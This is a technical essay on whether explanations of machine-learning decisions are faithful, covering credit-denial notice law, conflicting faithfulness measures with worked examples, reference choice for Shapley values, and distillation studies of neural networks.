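Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the value of an explanation depends on whether the people giving and receiving it want the same thing. Developers looking for faults in their own model want an accurate explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan would prefer one that the customer cannot use to challenge the decision.

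The bank usually has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four standard methods to one prediction about a person's income and got different answers about which features mattered most. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, each naming a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. All of them can be true, so the bank can pick the one least likely to cause it trouble without saying anything false. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

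Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can submit cases to the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats different groups. An examiner without that access cannot check whether an explanation is related to the model at all.

Defendants do not have access to all the risk variables or the scoring process behind their COMPAS scores. Northpointe says that every agency using its tools does, but Rudin and colleagues reply that this access does not extend to the person being scored. In Wisconsin, a pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score must warn the court that the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors. Errors in criminal records have led to incorrect scores, which the people affected could not correct after the decision.

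Bordt and colleagues hold that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision, but a specific question about the decision can still have a definite answer. For example, a defendant whose form wrongly lists three prior arrests instead of one could ask what score the correct form would have produced. The company could find out by rerunning its software with the corrected form, and an independent examiner with access to the software could check the result.

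## Reasons for credit denial: when faithfulness measures disagree

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles every rejected credit applicant in the United States to a statement of "the specific reasons" for the lender's decision, whereas defendants cannot find out how COMPAS arrived at their scores. The same part of the U.S. Code, titled *Scope of prohibition*, also bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics.

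Shanklin and colleagues, who use these statements as their case study, find two purposes for them in the law's history. A lender that has to explain its decisions is less likely to discriminate, and an applicant who knows the reasons can correct an error or improve the next application, but false reasons serve neither purpose.

### What a lender must disclose

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues. A lender has to state its principal reasons, and telling applicants that their score was too low does not count. The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, covers lenders that use a scoring system:

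- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the notice has to name it, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
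- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

The first two points amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If a lender's model used only income, a notice that gave the applicant's postcode as the reason for denial would violate both.

In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) announced that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. It set out this position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which it withdrew on 12 May 2025 along with many other guidance documents. The circular only interpreted existing law, so the duty to give accurate reasons remained. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the withdrawal affected neither the Act nor the official interpretation.

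A larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B itself. According to the CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendment removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) that the rule took effect on 21 July.

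The rule kept the notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, which is the kind of discrimination a truthful notice is most likely to deter. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued to overturn the rule. A press release from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), describes a challenge to the same three changes and does not mention the notices.

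Some states are adding their own duties. From January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

In the leading European Union case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the scoring company had given her false information, since that information showed her credit standing as very good. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result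 might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

Neither the American rules nor the European judgment sets out a mathematical test of whether a stated reason is accurate. Researchers have proposed many such tests, which can produce opposite results for the same explanation.

### Three families of measures

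Shanklin and colleagues sort eight measures into three families, according to what each one takes an explanation to claim.

Measures in the first family test whether attributions predict changes in the model's output, or at least rise and fall with them. The infidelity score does this with a squared error, and faithfulness correlation uses a correlation instead.

In the second kind of measure, changing the features named in the explanation should change the model's output. The main example is comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for text classifiers. It is how far the classifier's score falls when the named words are deleted. Deletion tests for heatmaps do the same with pixels.

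The third family of measures tests whether the named features are enough to preserve the output. Sufficiency, also from DeYoung and colleagues, deletes everything except the named words. Insertion tests for heatmaps belong to this family, as does PGU, which adds noise to the features the explanation ranks low and checks that the output barely changes.

Let $R$ be the set of named features and $s$ the model's score for the outcome to be explained, so that for a denial a higher score means a stronger case for denying. Write $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without the named features and $x^{R}$ for the input with only those features. Then

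$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score fell when the named features were removed, and low sufficiency is good because it means the score fell little when only those features were kept. Low sufficiency is a weaker condition than the logical sufficiency of Huang and Marques-Silva, which guarantees the output for any values of the other features, because it is measured with only one set of replacement values.

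An explanation that names every feature has a sufficiency of zero, which is a perfect score, so these measures are useful only for comparing explanations of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues average the results over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. In a credit notice, the advice to give no more than four reasons limits the explanation's length.

### A lender that says "or" and a lender that says "and"

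Suppose two lenders each check for a past bankruptcy ($x_1$) and an unpaid debt ($x_2$), coded as 1 if present and 0 if not. An output of 1 means denial. The first lender denies anyone with either problem, and the second denies only people with both. Both lenders deny an applicant at $(1,1)$, who has both problems, and each sends a notice that names only the bankruptcy.

| | First lender: $x_1$ or $x_2$ | Second lender: $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
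|---|---|---|
| Output for the applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only the bankruptcy | 1 | 0 |
| Output without the bankruptcy | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency (0 is best) | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 is best) | 0 | 1 |

The first lender's notice is perfectly sufficient but not at all comprehensive, and the second's is the reverse. Better measurement could not remove the conflict, because each model has only four possible inputs and every number in the table is exact.

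Removing the factors a notice names leaves only the factors it omits, so the notice's comprehensiveness equals the sufficiency score of the omitted factors. A notice is therefore sufficient if the factors it names could have caused the denial alone, and comprehensive if the factors it omits could not have caused it alone.

The difference matters to the applicant because, if the bankruptcy is a clerical error, correcting it wins a loan from the second lender but not from the first. Yet the first lender's notice is hardly false, since the bankruptcy was enough for a denial. The CFPB interpretation gives bankruptcy as an example of a factor that can trigger an automatic denial, and requires a lender that denies credit on such grounds to disclose the specific factor. The notice is flawed because it omits the unpaid debt, which was also enough for a denial. Naming both factors would score perfectly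 on both measures for both lenders.

Shapley values do not distinguish the two lenders, even though correcting one factor would reverse the denial only at the second. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, each factor gets one half at both lenders. Whichever factor is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 at the first lender, and whichever is added second does so at the second lender.

### One model, three winners

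A notice that names enough factors can satisfy both measures, but a limit on its length forces a choice. To prove that all three families can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four inputs, all equal to 1 and with a baseline of 0. Its output is 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three attributions, taking the two highest-ranked inputs as the rationale:

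| Attribution | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is best) | Sufficiency (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution has a perfect infidelity score because it matches the four single removals exactly. But inputs 1 and 2 alone preserve only 1 of the 20 points, so it comes last on sufficiency. It also comes last on comprehensiveness, because the output is still 6 without them. Switching an input on never lowers the model's output, so the conflict does not come from erratic responses to strange inputs.

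### A bank's method for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues then turn to a procedure that Nair and colleagues, researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, proposed in 2022. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that would make sense as reasons. Several measures of credit history might form one factor.
2. Choose an approved applicant, real or hypothetical, as the reference.
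3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors with Shapley values. The score is the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a default probability $p$.
4. Name the factors with the largest values.

Suppose an applicant has four weaknesses compared with the reference. Late payments (delinquency) add 3 to the log-odds, and recent credit checks (inquiries) add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit (high utilisation) add 4 together but nothing separately. When the factors are added one at a time, whichever of this pair comes second contributes the whole 4. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. A notice with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries.

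However, correcting either the history or the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the factors in the notice. Suppose the applicant needs a reduction of 3.5 to qualify and the utilisation figure is wrong. Correcting it would be enough to get the loan, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Correcting an error in the delinquency or the inquiries alone would not be enough.

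The possible notices can be compared on all three families of measures. For the first family, Shanklin and colleagues show that the bank's procedure ranks notices in the same order as a variant of faithfulness correlation. The variant switches some of the factors to the reference applicant's values. For each switch it records the drop in the log-odds and the share of the named factors that were among those switched, then correlates the two. With four factors there are 14 such switches, and those involving one or three factors count twice as much as those involving two. In this example the results are:

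| Factors in the notice | Correlation (high is best) | Sufficiency (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) | Largest drop from correcting one named factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 0.69 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Short history, delinquency | 0.60 | 6.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Short history, inquiries | 0.51 | 7 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Short history, utilisation | 0.43 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |

Utilisation could replace short history in the second and third rows without changing the numbers. The bank's notice is best on correlation and sufficiency. The notice that names short history and delinquency is best on comprehensiveness, because correcting both would remove 7. A lender that ranked the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would name short history and utilisation. That notice is worst on comprehensiveness, because correcting the second factor adds nothing once the applicant has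 corrected the first. Even with complete knowledge of this model, the lender can defend three different notices.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each alone does not always work either. Suppose a short history or high utilisation is enough to add the 4 points, as with the lender that says "or". If an applicant has both, correcting one changes nothing, so both would score zero and neither would appear in the notice, although together they account for the largest penalty. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this and do not propose the method as a replacement.

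The grouping in the first step also affects the result. If the lender combined history and utilisation into a single factor called "use of credit", that factor would get the whole 4 and come first in the notice. The official interpretation requires the notice to give the principal reasons but not the size of their contributions, and it does not settle how to divide a joint effect. The Shapley ranking makes sense if a principal reason is a factor with a large share of the responsibility for the score. If the notice is mainly for helping applicants find errors, there is a good case for mentioning utilisation.

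### The choice of reference applicant

Every number in that example also depends on the reference applicant. Take a simpler lender whose risk score adds 0.04 for each percentage point of utilisation and subtracts 0.15 for each year of credit history. It denies anyone with a score above zero. An applicant with 60% utilisation and four years of history scores 1.8. Because this model is linear, each factor's Shapley value is just its weight times the gap between the applicant and the reference:

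| Reference | Utilisation | Years of history | Due to utilisation | Due to history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved applicant | 30% | 8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Average of all applicants | 45% | 14 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Very strong applicant | 10% | 20 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The main reason for the denial is utilisation if the lender compares the applicant with someone who barely qualified, and history in the other two cases. All three describe the same model correctly, but they answer different questions.

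Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. A denial notice should show where the application fell short of qualifying, not how it differs from an excellent one. In this example, the applicant could qualify by cutting utilisation to 15%, but would have to wait 12 years to qualify through history alone.

The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, and Nair and colleagues discuss using the point on the approval threshold closest to the applicant. Their illustration instead uses a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature. A profile built one feature at a time may not resemble any real applicant, and the model's score for it may then be unreliable.

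The official interpretation only partly supports Shanklin and colleagues. The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average among all applicants, including those denied. A lender may use either, or any method with substantially similar results, so in the example above it could lawfully give either reason first.

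### An incomplete definition or bad measures?

Explanation methods also disagree with one another, including the four that Bordt and colleagues compared. Krishna and colleagues (2024), cited by Shanklin and colleagues, call this "the disagreement problem" in their paper's title. Choosing the method with the best faithfulness score can settle such disagreements only if the faithfulness measures agree.

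One response to this disagreement is that many of the measures are bad. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, to measures for heatmaps. According to Shanklin and colleagues, they found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Work on graph neural networks has raised doubts about whether faithfulness is a sensible goal there.

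Shanklin and colleagues hold instead that the definition of faithfulness is incomplete, because a list of factors does not specify what is being claimed. Whoever designs a measure has to decide which claim to test, which changed inputs to test it on and how to combine the results.

To support this view, they write all eight measures in a common form with those three choices as its parts, and show that the form reproduces each measure's rankings exactly. In the example of the two lenders, comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree about the bankruptcy notice even when both are exact. More careful measurement therefore need not bring the measures closer together, as it would if they were imperfect instruments for the same quantity.

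However, a measure can fit the common form without being reasonable. Reversing the sign of comprehensiveness would produce a measure that still fits the form but gives high scores to explanations that name features whose removal makes no difference. Shanklin and colleagues would have to reject this measure because no use of an explanation could justify it. Their framework makes the choices behind a measure explicit, but arguments for or against those choices have to come from elsewhere.

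Some measures also fail at their intended task. The infidelity score did so on Selbæk and Hammer's shuffled explanations, and deletion tests can do so when they leave grey holes in photographs. Differences in purpose between measures do not excuse either problem. Shanklin and colleagues accept that unfamiliar inputs can distort a measure, but they treat a measure's reliability as a separate question from whether it tests the right claim.

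Showing that a faithfulness measure is reliable takes different evidence from showing that it suits its purpose. Damaging an explanation and checking whether its score falls can reveal an unreliable measure, but it cannot show that a reliable one is suitable. Even a flawless test of sufficiency would not tell a credit applicant which error to correct. The disagreement that Tomsett and colleagues found could come from unreliable measures or from measures that test different claims, which should not be expected to agree.

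For credit notices, the choice of claim is probably the harder problem. A lender can run its own model on any changed application, and an application usually has far fewer features to test than an image has pixels. But the lender also chooses the grouping, the reference and the ranking rule. If it could choose these after seeing the results, it could often find an innocuous notice that scores well on some measure. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices behind an evaluation and the reasons for them. If lenders also had to fix those choices before assessing any applications, an examiner with access to the model could recalculate the reasons for each denial and check that the notice followed the stated method.

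## Distilling networks into readable models: two experiments

A credit notice explains one decision, while distillation produces a readable student of the whole model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the teacher on a set of inputs and record its outputs. The true labels play no part.
2. Train a readable student to predict those outputs from the same inputs.
3. Compare the two models' outputs on inputs that the student did not see during training.
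4. Read the student's rules, weights or curves as a description of the teacher.

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1995 to make the networks easier to understand. Later researchers, starting with Buciluă and colleagues in 2006, trained small models to imitate large ones because small models run faster and take less computation. Tan, Caruana and colleagues returned to the goal of explanation in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), comparing distilled models directly with SHAP and other explanation methods. Three of these researchers had also worked on Distill-and-Compare, the study of COMPAS.

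### LIME is distillation around one input

For a teacher $f$ and inputs $x^1, \dots, x^n$, the usual way to train a student $g$ is to minimise the average squared gap between the two models' outputs:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x^j) - g(x^j)\bigr)^2$$

LIME is also a form of distillation, because it minimises a weighted version of the same gap over perturbed copies of a single input. It differs from distilling a whole model in the region the student has to fit and, often, in the student's form.

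Covering a wider region makes an explanation more useful only if the student's form can match the network across that region. Suppose that a network's risk score is the square of the number of degrees by which a patient's temperature differs from normal. For a patient one degree above normal, LIME with very small perturbations gives a slope of 2 per degree, which is correct near that temperature. A linear student fitted to patients spread evenly from two degrees below normal to two degrees above has a slope of zero, which suggests that temperature is irrelevant. A quadratic student reproduces the network exactly.

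Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, give reasons to prefer a student of the whole model. It doesn't need perturbed inputs, which may be unlike any real case. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited LIME's use of such inputs to get innocuous explanations for racist and sexist models, a trick that would not work against a student trained only on real cases. A single student also applies to future predictions, whereas LIME's local weights are hard to combine into a general account. A simple student may fail at the harder task of fitting a whole model, but the failure will show up as a gap between the two models' outputs.

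### Neural networks as sums of curves

Tan and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets. Two of the networks predicted bike rentals and an online lender's risk scores. The others classified pneumonia patients, FICO credit applicants and telescope recordings from the Magic dataset. The main networks had two hidden layers of 512 units each.

They distilled each network into a sum of one-feature curves, $h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$. Distill-and-Compare used the same form but also included the joint effects of two features. They built the curves either from splines, which are smooth, or from many small decision trees, which can follow sudden jumps.

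For the comparison, every rival method also had to produce one curve per feature. Partial dependence already does this by setting a feature to the same value in every case, averaging the network's outputs, and repeating this for other values. SHAP gives a separate attribution for each case, so Tan and colleagues averaged the attributions of all cases that shared a value. The SHAP curve at 10 degrees, for example, is the average attribution for temperature among all training cases at 10 degrees. They did the same with the gradient multiplied by the feature's value.

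The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) of each set of curves in reproducing the network's outputs. Lower is better, and the columns use different units.

| Explanation | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, from trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Distilled, from splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
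| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| SHAP, averaged | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Gradient, averaged | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The distilled students have the lowest error on every dataset. On loan scores, their error is less than half that of the next-best method, but on the FICO data the methods barely differ. The FICO errors are in log-odds, so for an applicant with a predicted probability of 50%, an error of 0.14 is about 3.5 percentage points and an error of 0.16 is about 4. Tan and colleagues observe that many features in the FICO data have almost straight-line effects, which would leave little room for the methods to differ.

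### Why the students had an advantage

The table reports the same quantity that Tan and colleagues minimised when they trained the students. Every rival in the table is also a sum of one-feature curves. Apart from estimation error, the student is the best such sum for data like the training data, so the rivals could not have beaten it by much. Square had the same advantage when Yeh and colleagues scored it on the removals they had optimised it for.

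A lower error does not guarantee a truer explanation either. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, and the two inputs are always equal in the data, so the outputs are 0, 1 and 4. Partial dependence gives each input a straight line, and the two lines together predict $-\tfrac13$, $\tfrac53$ and $\tfrac{11}{3}$. A distilled student can match all three outputs exactly by using the square of the first input as one curve and a flat line as the other, but it then wrongly implies that the second input has no effect. Partial dependence has a larger error but correctly shows that both inputs affect the output.

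The comparison also puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because Lundberg and Lee designed it to explain individual predictions. SHAP values for one applicant add up to the network's score for that applicant, but they no longer do once they are averaged over everyone who shares a feature value. Tan and colleagues report that, measured against the true loan scores, the unaveraged SHAP values had an error of 1.99, close to the network's own 1.91, while the averaged curves had an error of 5.10. The distilled students had errors of 2.34 and 2.35.

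Unaveraged SHAP would therefore probably reproduce the network's output more accurately than the students do. That would not prove it more faithful, because any attribution that satisfies completeness reproduces the score, even if it divides the credit wrongly. Output error is a reasonable test of curves that have to predict new cases, but it can't show whether a student is more faithful than a local attribution.

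A student can rank first and still be far from its teacher. On bike rentals, the students differed from the network by 0.92, while the network differed from the true labels by 0.38. A sum of one-feature curves leaves out interactions, and this network depended on a strong one between the hour and the type of day. On working days, demand peaks from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening, while at weekends it peaks in the middle of the day. A single curve for the hour has to blend the two patterns, so it describes neither correctly. When Tan and colleagues let the student use pairs of features, its error against the true labels fell from 0.98 to 0.60.

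### Tests with a known answer

Some of Tan and colleagues' other tests are better evidence about faithfulness, because the researchers knew in advance what a correct explanation should show. In one, they generated data from a formula that sums eight terms, each using one feature, and added two features of pure noise. The students' curves for the noise features stayed close to zero.

They also trained a large and a small network on these data. The students' curves differed between the two networks, so they reflected the networks and not only the data. The large network should make larger errors where its curves departed from the formula, and it did, with an error of 0.17 on those inputs compared with 0.14 overall. The small network should make smaller errors where its curves matched the formula, and its error there was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall. The differences are small, but both predictions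 could have failed.

The study's later version, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2023), reports that partial dependence does about equally well on this formula. It omits the table of errors against the teacher and compares the explanations only on how well they predict the true labels. This is a weaker test of faithfulness, because an explanation can predict the labels well without resembling the network.

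In another test, Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia data in which experts had sorted blood oxygen and breathing rate into a few bands. The student model was given only the original, continuous measurements, but its curves had steps at the edges of the bands. Those steps could have come only from the network's outputs.

Correlated features gave a less clear result. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of bike rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, retrained the network and distilled it again. The student's curve for temperature had the expected bump, but its curve for how warm the day felt had one too. The two features have a correlation of 0.988, so the network may have learned to use both, or the student may have divided one effect between them. To find out, someone would have to change one feature without the other and see how the network's predictions change.

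Tan and colleagues did run a direct test of this kind on the FICO network. Lenders expected its output to fall as the number of months since the applicant's most recent account increased, but the student's curve rose, as did the curves from the three rival methods. The researchers then set the feature to a range of values for every applicant and found that the network's prediction rose for 70% of them. The curve was therefore right about the general trend, but using it to explain individual decisions would have given the wrong direction for many of the remaining 30%.

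The later version also reports a study of whether people can read the students. Fifty people with some training in machine learning or a related field each used one student of the bike rental network. Of those who saw curves, 45% correctly ranked five features by importance, while none of those who saw a four-level decision tree did. A third of the people with curves spotted an error in the data, compared with 8% of those with the tree. A tree needed six levels and 64 leaves to match the accuracy of the curves, and it was hard to read even on a screen. Small trees were better for working out how a change in temperature would affect the prediction. Everyone who saw a two-level tree could do this, but only 14% of those who saw two curves could.

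The correct ranking in this study came from the student models rather than from tests on the network, so the results show which student models are readable to people but not which ones describe the network accurately.

### Linear students of hospital coding models

Most American insurers require hospitals to label each patient's stay with codes for diagnoses and procedures. In *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022) distilled three neural networks that predict these codes from the summary a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital. They used 47,724 summaries for intensive-care patients, with 8,922 possible codes.

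Of the three networks, DR-CAML also highlights the passages it gives the most weight. HAN was not designed to explain its predictions, and TransICD covered only the 50 most common codes.

For each code, Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained a linear student that predicts the logarithm of the network's probability by adding up one weight per word in the summary, ignoring word order. A doctor can read a single student by looking up the weight of any word, but nobody could read the whole set. Each student has about 50,000 weights, so the students for all 8,922 codes have up to 446 million, compared with about six million in DR-CAML itself, although the training method sets many of the students' weights to zero.

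Wood-Doughty and colleagues compared the students with a logistic regression of equal complexity that they had trained on the true codes. It never saw the networks' outputs. The table shows how well each linear model predicted the networks' decisions to assign a code, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Network | Linear model | Macro AUC | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | Student | 0.980 | 0.052 | 0.416 |
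| DR-CAML | Trained on true codes | 0.734 | 0.012 | 0.353 |
| HAN | Student | 0.975 | 0.014 | 0.454 |
| HAN | Trained on true codes | 0.885 | 0.017 | 0.511 |
| TransICD | Student | 0.960 | 0.507 | 0.592 |
| TransICD | Trained on true codes | 0.894 | 0.476 | 0.580 |

The students have the higher AUC for all three networks. But on F1, the regression trained without HAN's outputs matched HAN's decisions better than HAN's student did.

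The paper shows that a linear model trained on a network's outputs usually resembles the network more than one trained on the true codes does, as one would expect. Despite its title, it does not test whether distillation is more faithful than attribution. It discusses LIME and SHAP but measures neither.

### How AUC can be 0.980 when F1 is 0.052

AUC measures ranking. For one code, it is the probability that the student gives a higher output to a random summary to which DR-CAML assigns the code than to a random summary to which DR-CAML does not. F1 measures yes-or-no decisions, and here the student assigns a code when its output is above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the student's assignments that match DR-CAML's with the share of DR-CAML's assignments that the student finds. "Macro" means that every code counts equally, so the many rare codes dominate the average. "Micro" pools all the decisions,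 so common codes count for more.

Suppose DR-CAML assigns a rare code to 2 of 1,000 summaries, and the student's outputs are 0.3 and 0.2 for those two and below 0.1 for the others. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1. But no output reaches the threshold of 0.5, so the student never assigns the code and its F1 is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would raise the F1 to 1.

A different threshold does not always help. Suppose instead that 20 of the other 998 summaries get higher outputs than the two that DR-CAML selected. The AUC is still 0.98, because each of the two outranks 978 of the 998. To find both, however, the student would also have to assign the code to the 20 wrong summaries, giving an F1 of

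$$\frac{2 \times 2}{2 \times 2 + 20} = \tfrac16$$

and no threshold does better.

In their earlier paper, Wood-Doughty and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the first cause, saying that the students' outputs are not properly scaled probabilities, so 0.5 is an arbitrary cut-off. They left rescaling for future work, so it isn't clear how much it would narrow the gap. TransICD's student dealt only with common codes and had a much higher macro F1, which suggests that rarity also contributes.

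The low F1 affects how a hospital could use the students. Wood-Doughty and colleagues acknowledge that no post-hoc method is perfectly faithful, and they suggest checking that the student and the network agree on an important prediction before using the student to explain it. With a threshold of 0.5, DR-CAML's student would often fail this check when DR-CAML assigned a rare code, so the hospital couldn't use the student to explain some of the least routine predictions.

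### Matching outputs without matching reasons

Even when a student passes the check, it may arrive at its output differently from the network. Because the students ignore word order, they give the same output for "pneumonia but no fracture" and "fracture but no pneumonia". A network that processes words in sequence can give different outputs for the two. Each word also has the same weight in every summary, so a student cannot describe a network in which a word's effect depends on its context.

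Words that tend to appear together, such as the names of a disease and the drug that treats it, create the same problem as income and postcode. The training method favours students with few non-zero weights, so it may keep the word that doesn't affect the network's output and drop the one that does.

DR-CAML highlights passages of its own, which makes a partial check possible. For the code "foreign body in main bronchus", DR-CAML and its student chose almost the same passage, about an examination of the airways that found a large plug of mucus. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that in this case the student matches both DR-CAML's predictions and how it makes them. They don't report how often the passages match across all the summaries.

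In other cases the passages differed. For a haemorrhoids code, the student chose a passage from the patient's medical history that includes the word "hemorrhoids", while DR-CAML highlighted a negative colonoscopy finding. The student's passage is a more convincing reason for the code, but if DR-CAML relied on the colonoscopy, that passage is a less faithful explanation of DR-CAML's prediction.

DR-CAML's highlights cannot settle the question, because they show its attention weights, and researchers dispute whether such weights faithfully describe a network's reasoning. A better test, which Wood-Doughty and colleagues did not run, would be to delete "hemorrhoids" from the summary and see whether DR-CAML's output falls by the amount the student's weight predicts. Repeating this for many words gives the infidelity score, which would work equally well for LIME and SHAP.

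The researchers estimated how convincing a doctor would find the passages. No doctor rated the students' passages, so they trained a classifier to predict one clinician's ratings from an earlier study. The classifier was right only 67.2% of the time, which left too much uncertainty to distinguish the students from the other methods.

Attribution methods can also match a model's output while misjudging the importance of individual features. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) found this by testing LIME, SHAP and other methods on models built from known sums of terms.

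### Distillation in 2026

Researchers now also use distillation to grade attributions. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) extracted maps from teacher translation models showing how much each source word contributed to each translated word. They then fed these maps into a new, smaller student model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each word gets. They reason that a map should help the student translate if it captures how the teacher works.

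They tested translation from German, French and Arabic into English. Maps taken from the teacher's attention were among the three kinds that helped most. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP helped less, and less consistently.

However, a map can help the student without being faithful to the teacher. If a bilingual person drew a map of which words correspond in the two sentences, it would probably help the student even if the teacher worked differently. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also computed the maps from complete translations, which gave the student information that a translator would not normally have. They call this an idealised setting and use the scores only to compare methods. Attention maps may also have an advantage because the student receives every map through its own attention. When the researchers trained another network to reproduce the maps, those it reproduced most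 accurately were also the most helpful to students. The ranking may therefore depend on how easily a student can use a map as well as on how well the map describes the teacher.

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) distills neural networks into readable models that replace them. These models consist of logic gates, each of which applies an operation such as "and" or "or" to two inputs. One model, which detects hepatitis C, needs only four of the 12 available measurements. For one patient, seven of the model's signals pointed to "healthy" and eight to "disease". A reader can trace each signal back to a condition such as a liver enzyme being above a certain level.

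Such an explanation is exact for the student but may not be true of the teacher. Suh and Jha measured the students' accuracy on 20 datasets, but not how often they agreed with their teachers. On a heart disease dataset, the best student had a balanced accuracy (which weights every class equally) of 86.6%, compared with 83.8% for its teacher. The two models must therefore have made different predictions in some cases, and the student's explanations of those predictions cannot be true of the teacher. On a pancreatic cancer dataset, the best student scored 56.8% and the teacher 83.7%. If both figures come from the same patients, the models disagreed on at least 27% of them, again weighting every class equally. This would matter to someone who kept using the teacher and showed people the student's explanations, but Suh and Jha discard the teacher after training.

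In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) distil a predictor and its explanation. The predictor estimates how much an advanced mathematics course would raise an American pupil's chance of going to a four-year college. A separate method divides each estimate into contributions from the pupil's characteristics, and a large language model describes them in a paragraph. Pan and colleagues then train a small language model to produce the estimate, the explanation and a recommendation from the pupil's characteristics alone. The small model runs on a laptop, so pupils' records can stay on the machine.

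They checked the small model's explanations for 1,834 pupils it had not seen in training, and 98.8% passed. But the check compares each explanation with the list of contributions that the small model wrote, so it mainly tests whether the text matches the model's own numbers. The small model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.71 with the predictor's. They were also too close to the average, rising by about 5.5 percentage points when the predictor's rose by 10. The two models agreed on the most important characteristic for 81% of pupils.

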